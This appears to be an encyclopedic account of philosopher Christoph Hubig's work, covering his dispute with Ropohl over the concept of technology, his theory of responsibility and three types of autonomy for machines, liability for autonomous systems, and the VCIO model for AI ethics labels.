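Hubig and Ropohl were old allies. Hubig's 2004 essay on means and medium had appeared in a book in Ropohl's honour, and in 2013 the two published a new edition of a guide to the classics of their field with Alois Huning. But they disagreed about what a philosopher of technology should do first.

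Ropohl wanted a general theory of technology that both engineers and social scientists could use. His definition covers useful artificial objects and the activities of making and using them. He classified the objects' functions as converting, transporting or storing matter, energy or information. In *Technikbegriffe zwischen Äquivokation und Reflexion*, Ropohl begins with the confusing variety of meanings of the German word *Technik*, which may refer to artefacts, a skill, a body of knowledge, a form of action or the essence of human mastery over the world. He asks whether these are just different meanings of one word.

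Hubig answered in 2006 that they look that way from the standpoint of a theory, because theorists have to compare things of the same kind and must first settle on one meaning. He wanted to ask what leads people to regard something as technical. In this approach, *Technik* names a perspective rather than a class of objects. He called his approach complementary to Ropohl's and conceded that reflection needs a theory to start from.

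In the yearbook Hubig replied to Ropohl's remarks on his understanding of technology. The title of his reply contrasts analysis and reflection as starting points, and a second essay is about what thinking in terms of possibilities contributes to the philosophy of technology. The titles indicate fairly well where the two disagree. An analysis of the road network using Ropohl's approach would cover the roads and vehicles, the authorities that build and maintain the roads, and the drivers. One using Hubig's would examine how the network came to determine what counts as a reasonable journey.

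A follower of Ropohl could object that a "space of possibilities" is only the set of states a system can be in, so a complete description of the system already includes it. Hubig can reply that somebody must first decide which states are worth describing, and that existing technology influences this decision. The reply seems right, but Ropohl's description remains just as useful. Hubig's question doesn't help predict a traffic jam, but it does help when a town has discussed only how to widen the road to the hospital and not whether patients should have to drive there.

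When Ropohl died, Hubig wrote two obituaries, which appeared in 2017. One has the title "More than a Philosopher of Technology".

### China and the volumes in his honour

Hubig first taught as a guest at Dalian University of Technology in north-east China in 2004 and has been an honorary professor there since. The university made him a "senior consultant" in 2007, and Fudan University in Shanghai made him a distinguished fellow in 2017. Chinese journals and collections published his essays on technology assessment, institutions and provisional morality from 2005 onwards, and a Chinese translation of volume 2 followed. Chinese readers have therefore had access to more of his ethics than of his theory of media. His central chapter on technology as a medium was published in Czech in a Prague volume on media studies in 2016.

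Two books honour his work. Peter Fischer, Andreas Luckner and Ulrike Ramming edited *Reflexion des Möglichen* ("Reflection on the Possible") in 2012. Philipp Richter, Jan Müller and Michael Nerurkar edited *Möglichkeiten der Reflexion* ("Possibilities of Reflection") in 2018, the year he retired. The publisher's synopsis of the second book, available from the bookseller Blackwell's, describes technology as the general medium of human action as a leitmotif of his philosophy. It adds that this idea has long shaped debate in the field, though a synopsis cannot establish that. The book's contributors did include philosophers with their own approaches to technology, such as Armin Grunwald and Alfred Nordmann.

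In the Darmstadt master's thesis *Vom Sachsystem der Mittel zum Medium der Arbeit*, for which Hubig was first examiner, Blöhbaum (2021) starts from Marx and applies Hubig's idea of technology as a medium to industrial machinery, examining it as a medium of work. The title combines *Sachsystem*, Ropohl's word for an artefact, with Hubig's term "medium".

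## Responsibility for autonomous systems and AI ethics, 2014 to the present

According to his publication list, Hubig co-wrote two works in 2014 on how human control changes when machines learn: an essay on autonomy with Sebastian Harrach and a Fraunhofer report with Bruno Gransche and others. In 2015, he distinguished three types of autonomy in volume 3 of *Die Kunst des Möglichen*. He applied the distinction to responsibility in a 2019 chapter, *Haben autonome Maschinen Verantwortung?* ("Do Autonomous Machines Have Responsibility?"), for a book on autonomous systems and work. He answers that they do not, at least in the full sense, and much of the chapter is about how people should divide responsibility among themselves.

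### What responsibility requires

Hubig sees responsibility as something people attribute to others or to themselves, not as a property they can discover in a thing. They often attribute it carelessly, as when they hold electric cars responsible for job losses in gearbox factories. He asks seven questions about any such claim: who is responsible, for what, in which domain (moral, legal, economic or political), by which standards, to whom, for what period and over what area.

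Suppose a learning system that plans production in a factory speeds up a line to meet a deadline, and a robot injures a worker. Whether the company must pay for that injury is a legal question. Its managers and other people may also have a duty to prevent future injuries, and whether they do is partly a moral question.

On Hubig's account, a person is responsible in the full sense if she meets five criteria:

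- She acts under rules she has set or accepted, free from outside determination and with real alternatives.
- She has intentional states, meaning that she is conscious of things in the world as desirable, avoidable and so on.
- She causes the action.
- She controls it while it is under way, and can change or abandon her aim.
- She can justify it by norms, as well as explain how it served her purpose.

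The criterion of causation is hard to apply when a harm has several causes. In the factory, perhaps nobody would have been hurt if a safety guard had been closed or the line had run at its old speed. An engineer in a laboratory could test this by removing one factor at a time. Hubig points out that this method often fails in social life, so people have to weigh the causes by judgement.

He calls responsibility that meets all five criteria "strong" and says that machines do not have it. A machine can have "weak" responsibility within the latitude people delegate to it, but those people remain responsible for delegating. He also mentions a simulated, "as-if" responsibility for robots that imitate moral behaviour. He argues that outward resemblance does not make a robot responsible, although it might be legally useful to treat one as if it were.

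Hubig had also called institutions "as-if subjects", but thought critics should hold them responsible. He does not compare institutions with machines. A plausible difference is that a company's members can change its rules, whereas the developers and operators who can change a machine are not part of it.

### Three types of autonomy

A machine has *operative autonomy* if it can choose the means to given ends based on how efficient and effective those means are. Systems that select a route or adapt a car's braking to the road and the driver's alertness have this autonomy, but cruise control does not.

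A system with *strategic autonomy* can also choose concrete ends under given general goals. The factory's planning system has it if it can decide which order to fill first, how much effort to spend on it and when to give up. It might take account of late deliveries, expected breakdowns and the strain on workers. Hubig considers the transition from operative to strategic autonomy fluid. Managers can also decide how far people should be able to intervene.

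People can delegate both of these, but they still have to justify how they set up the system. Somebody decided which circumstances its model includes and how much weight each one gets, and those decisions affect workers who may have other values. Justifying those decisions takes *moral autonomy*, the freedom to accept or reject the principles on which the system is built. Hubig holds that nobody can delegate or simulate this freedom.

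His argument relies on the distinction between the German verbs *erkennen* (to recognise, in the sense of detecting) and *anerkennen* (to acknowledge as valid). The planning system can detect a rule that limits the speed of the line, check whether the plant complies and slow the line down if it does not. Hubig argues that it cannot acknowledge that the rule ought to hold, because doing so also means committing oneself to answer for it.

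### Consciousness and self-consciousness

Hubig sees no reason to deny intelligent systems an elementary consciousness like that of higher animals. By this he means the ability to turn input from senses or sensors into representations, so that something counts *as* an obstacle or *as* worth pursuing. Machines acquire this ability through training. In supervised learning people label the examples, in unsupervised learning the system looks for groupings itself, and in reinforcement learning a reward function steers it towards a strategy. Hubig adds that the trainers' responsibilities differ accordingly. Labelling images badly, for example, is a different mistake from rewarding a planning system for speed alone.

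A system can also have a model of itself that covers what it knows and what it can do, but Hubig argues that such a model can never be complete. If the model leaves out the act of self-representation, it is incomplete. If it includes that act, the act appears in it as an object and is no longer the act of representing. People's models of themselves have the same limit, so the argument does little to distinguish people from machines.

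The separation depends on his account of human self-consciousness. People decide to recognise themselves as the ones who accept rules and act on them, and they can also refuse by saying "That wasn't me". He does not regard this self-consciousness as a better self-model. Someone who learns that her upbringing or shopping habits steer her choices has to take some attitude to this. She can go along with it or try to change it, even if she fails.

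Hubig contrasts this with what a machine could report about itself. It might state that it lacks information or has not finished learning, but it could not say that it had the chance to acquire a skill and did not want to because it did not accept the principles behind the task.

That contrast has become less useful since 2019, because language models now readily refuse tasks and cite principles as their reasons. Hubig could reply that they only simulate acknowledgement. But then no behaviour could count as evidence against him, and nobody can directly observe acknowledgement in another person either. He also starts from the view that responsibility exists because people attribute it. On that view, a society could begin attributing it to machines, and he would have to show why that was a mistake. The best reason is probably the practical one that blaming a machine makes it easier for the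 people who delegated to it to avoid blame.

### Working alongside machines

Hubig prefers the term "co-action" to "interaction" for work shared between a person and a robot, because the two form their expectations separately. Sociologists reserve "interaction" for cases like two workers carrying a heavy part together, who form expectations about each other's expectations and can talk if these don't match. A robot tracks a worker's movements and assigns her to a type of user by steps she cannot follow. Often its developers cannot follow them either and can inspect only the training conditions and the results.

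Co-action can pass for interaction as long as the machine's dispositions fit what people expect, as with cuddly robots for people with dementia. It reaches its limits when people change their minds for reasons no sensor can register, or deliberately trick the machine. In Hubig's example, manufacturers program cars to minimise injuries when a collision is unavoidable. The cars then tend to steer towards better-protected vehicles, which gives buyers a reason to choose a flimsy one. Drivers with a full car may also break traffic rules, expecting other cars to avoid hitting them. The example is about how people respond once they know the rule, whereas philosophers usually discuss such collisions as a dilemma about what the car should do.

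Hubig also gives the example of armed drones. People may give a drone's system too much authority to identify combatants because they want to avoid responsibility, and may then tolerate errors in telling soldiers from civilians.

Some sociologists attribute action partly to artefacts. Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer describe social action as distributed between human behaviour and technical artefacts. Bruno Latour, the best-known proponent of actor-network theory, wanted to stop dividing the world into human intention, technology and nature, and spoke of intentional, technical and natural "fragments" that develop only through their relations with one another. A speed bump, for instance, slows traffic through a combination of the planners' intention, the concrete and the drivers' concern for their suspension.

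Hubig accepts much of this as an account of how effects arise. He agrees that technical surroundings influence what people intend, and that nobody can simply attribute one part of an accident to the worker and another to the robot. But he assigns moral responsibility only to people. The planning system, the robot and the open guard may all have contributed to the injury, yet only people can be asked to justify the speed of the line. Supporters of distributed agency could reply that they are explaining actions, not assigning blame, in which case the two views are largely compatible.

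### Networks of responsibility

If an action cannot be traced to a single author, Hubig wants those involved to negotiate a "network of responsibility". They would decide which decisions to delegate to a machine and who is liable for damage, and would keep track of how the machine's dispositions and their own expectations develop. This requires transparency about the training conditions, the architecture and the results. In the factory, the supplier would have to disclose what it rewarded the planning system for, and the managers would have to say who may overrule the system.

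In *Benefits and Limits of Autonomous Systems in Public Security*, first published online in December 2019, Hubig (2020) makes a similar case for security technology. Some kinds of machine learning produce a black box, which makes it hard to trace who authored the system's actions. In *Digitalization and Its Security Manifestations*, their editorial for the same issue, Ellebrecht and Kaufmann (2020) note that such systems are especially common where decisions must be quick, as in mass panics and evacuations. A human supervisor also has little time to check anything in these situations.

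The EU's data protection regulation already restricts decisions made solely by automated processing. Hubig argues that any monitoring of such decisions has to cope with complex networks of responsibility, and he calls for a new legal framework and new terms of political negotiation. The 2019 chapter discusses three options for liability:

- An "electronic person", an idea the European Parliament put forward in 2017. Injured people could sue it, and it would pay from a fund to which everyone in the network contributed.
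- Wider strict liability, which applies without intent or negligence, as it does to the registered keepers of cars. It might even include users, on the principle that those who benefit from a system should bear its risks.
- Broader criteria for negligence, which would bring back the problem of working out who should have done what.

With the fund, a court would not have to divide up the blame after each accident, but somebody would still have to set the contributions. Hubig had found much the same difficulty in Hans Lenk's schemes for dividing responsibility among employees.

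The EU has since extended strict liability and has not created an electronic person. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers and other suppliers liable, but not ordinary users. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Timo Rademacher, another contributor to the security issue, bases a right to violate the law on the claim that moral autonomy belongs to people. Ellebrecht and Kaufmann report that he argues for this right and examines technical mechanisms that make unlawful acts impossible. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit would be an example. Its driver complies whether or not she accepts the limit, so she has no occasion to acknowledge it in Hubig's sense. On Hubig's theory this is a loss, though many people would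 accept it if it meant fewer deaths.

Hubig thinks liability is only part of the problem. He believes bargaining between interest groups cannot settle the large-scale design of these systems, because each group tries to get the most for itself. He proposes more bodies to evaluate and monitor the development and advise politicians. He also wants better basic income support, so that workers have time to adapt and do not have to defend every existing job. Extending his idea of parallel communication, he argues that people who work with the systems should be able to discuss them on demand.

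In 1991 he had opposed a central office for controlling technology because it would be too slow. The new bodies would support political decisions rather than replace them, but they too could lag behind the technology. He names the Chemie-Stiftung Sozialpartner-Akademie, an academy run by employers and unions in the chemical industry, as a small existing model.

### From a value to a rating

Hubig had written a discussion paper for that academy in 2016, *Indikatorenpolitik* ("Indicator Politics"). It gives the example of a lake where everyone wants good water quality, but people who drink the water want little phosphate in it, while fishers want more because it supports the food chain. The same phosphate reading is therefore good by one criterion and bad by another. Whoever chooses the criterion makes a value judgment, even if the measurement is exact.

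The paper became the basis of the VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables), which the AI Ethics Impact Group applied to AI in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). Hubig was one of the report's 17 authors. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, and the VDE, the German association for electrical engineering (separate from the VDI), led the group. Hubig's own list of publications dates the report to 2021.

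The report proposes a way to check whether AI systems meet general demands such as "AI should be transparent". A criterion specifies when a system fulfils or violates a value such as transparency. An indicator is a question that helps determine whether the criterion is met, and the observables are graded answers to that question. For transparency, the report proposes three criteria and twelve indicators. The table applies one indicator from each criterion to an imaginary program that sorts job applications.

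| Criterion | Indicator | Best and worst answers | The imaginary program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the data's origin | Is the origin documented? | Full logging and version control; no logging at all | The data supplier keeps the logs (middle) |
| Disclosure of the model's properties | Is it the simplest and most intelligible model, given efficiency and accuracy? | Evaluated, and yes; never evaluated | No, but the firm evaluated this and published the result (middle) |
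| Accessibility | Who can get information about the data and model? | Everyone; nobody | Only regulators, courts, researchers and similar bodies (next to worst) |

An assessor would answer the other nine questions in the same way and combine the results. The group treats each indicator as a necessary condition, so careful logging cannot make up for a lack of access. The levels reached can still reinforce or offset one another, and one result beyond an agreed limit can have a "killer" effect. Each value then gets a grade from A to G on a label like those for energy efficiency, according to HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart. The six values the group proposed for the label are transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

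The label describes the system, and a separate classification determines where it may be used. The group sorts applications into five classes by how much harm they could do and how dependent people are on the decision. Applications in class 0 need no ethical assessment, and those in class 4 may not use algorithmic decisions at all. A regulator could demand a minimum grade for the classes in between.

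### Do the grades hide conflicts?

Grades could conceal disagreements about values, but this is less of a problem for conflicts *between* values, because the label shows their grades side by side. If the firm published its training data, its program might earn a better grade for transparency and a worse one for privacy, and a buyer would see both. The AI Ethics Impact Group leaves it to regulators or users to rank the values in such cases. It suggests using Hubig's option and legacy values to decide. People would ask whether favouring privacy, for example, would narrow their later choices or weaken their ability to judge what they are doing.

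Conflicts *within* a value are more of a problem. A single grade for the lake's water quality would hide a choice somebody had already made between the drinkers and the fishers. Hubig acknowledges this with the phrase "indicator politics", and the group insists that people must deliberate about every level of the model because none follows logically from the one above. But a shopper comparing two labels took no part in that deliberation. She would need to see the indicators as well as the grade, which makes the label somewhat less convenient.

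Hubig also co-authored VDE SPEC 90012, the 2022 VDE specification based on the model. His list links him to its treatment of aggregation and of positive and negative "anchor indicators". The 2022 version rates five values. It drops environmental sustainability and replaces justice with fairness.

In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) tried the model on a robot that searches for radiological hazards and on a face-swapping program. They found it practical but objected that it contains no principles, despite the report's title. They distinguish values such as justice, which describe desirable states, from principles, which prescribe what developers should do. They therefore inserted a level of principles between values and criteria, and chose understanding, justice and well-being as their own starting values. They also expect the indicators to vary between systems,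 which would make it harder to compare very different products by their labels.

This is evidence that researchers can work with the model, but it is not an independent test because Hillerbrand also helped write the 2020 report. The OECD lists the framework in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but the listing does not show that any company or regulator uses it.

### Retirement and later work

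Hubig joined the federal research ministry's advisory board on civil security research in 2017. He retired in 2018 but continued teaching at TU Darmstadt without pay, according to his CV there. In 2019 he became an associate member of the University of Tübingen's International Centre for Ethics in the Sciences.

From 2019 he led work on AI and ethics in the VDI. The VDI presented its revised ethical principles in 2021. His 2020 CV lists the AI work but not the revision, so his part in the new text is uncertain.

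In 2022 Hubig, Petra Gehring and others produced guidance for university ethics committees that review AI research projects. ZEVEDI, a centre for responsible digitalisation in the state of Hesse, published it. Hubig remained a co-editor of the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie* until at least the 2023 volume. He also wrote about transhumanism and virtual reality.

*Handbuch Technikphilosophie* (Gutmann, Wiegerling and Rathgeber 2024), a reference work on the philosophy of technology, lists Hubig at Darmstadt. His chapter is on thinking, and Gransche, his co-author from 2014, wrote the one on technical autonomy.
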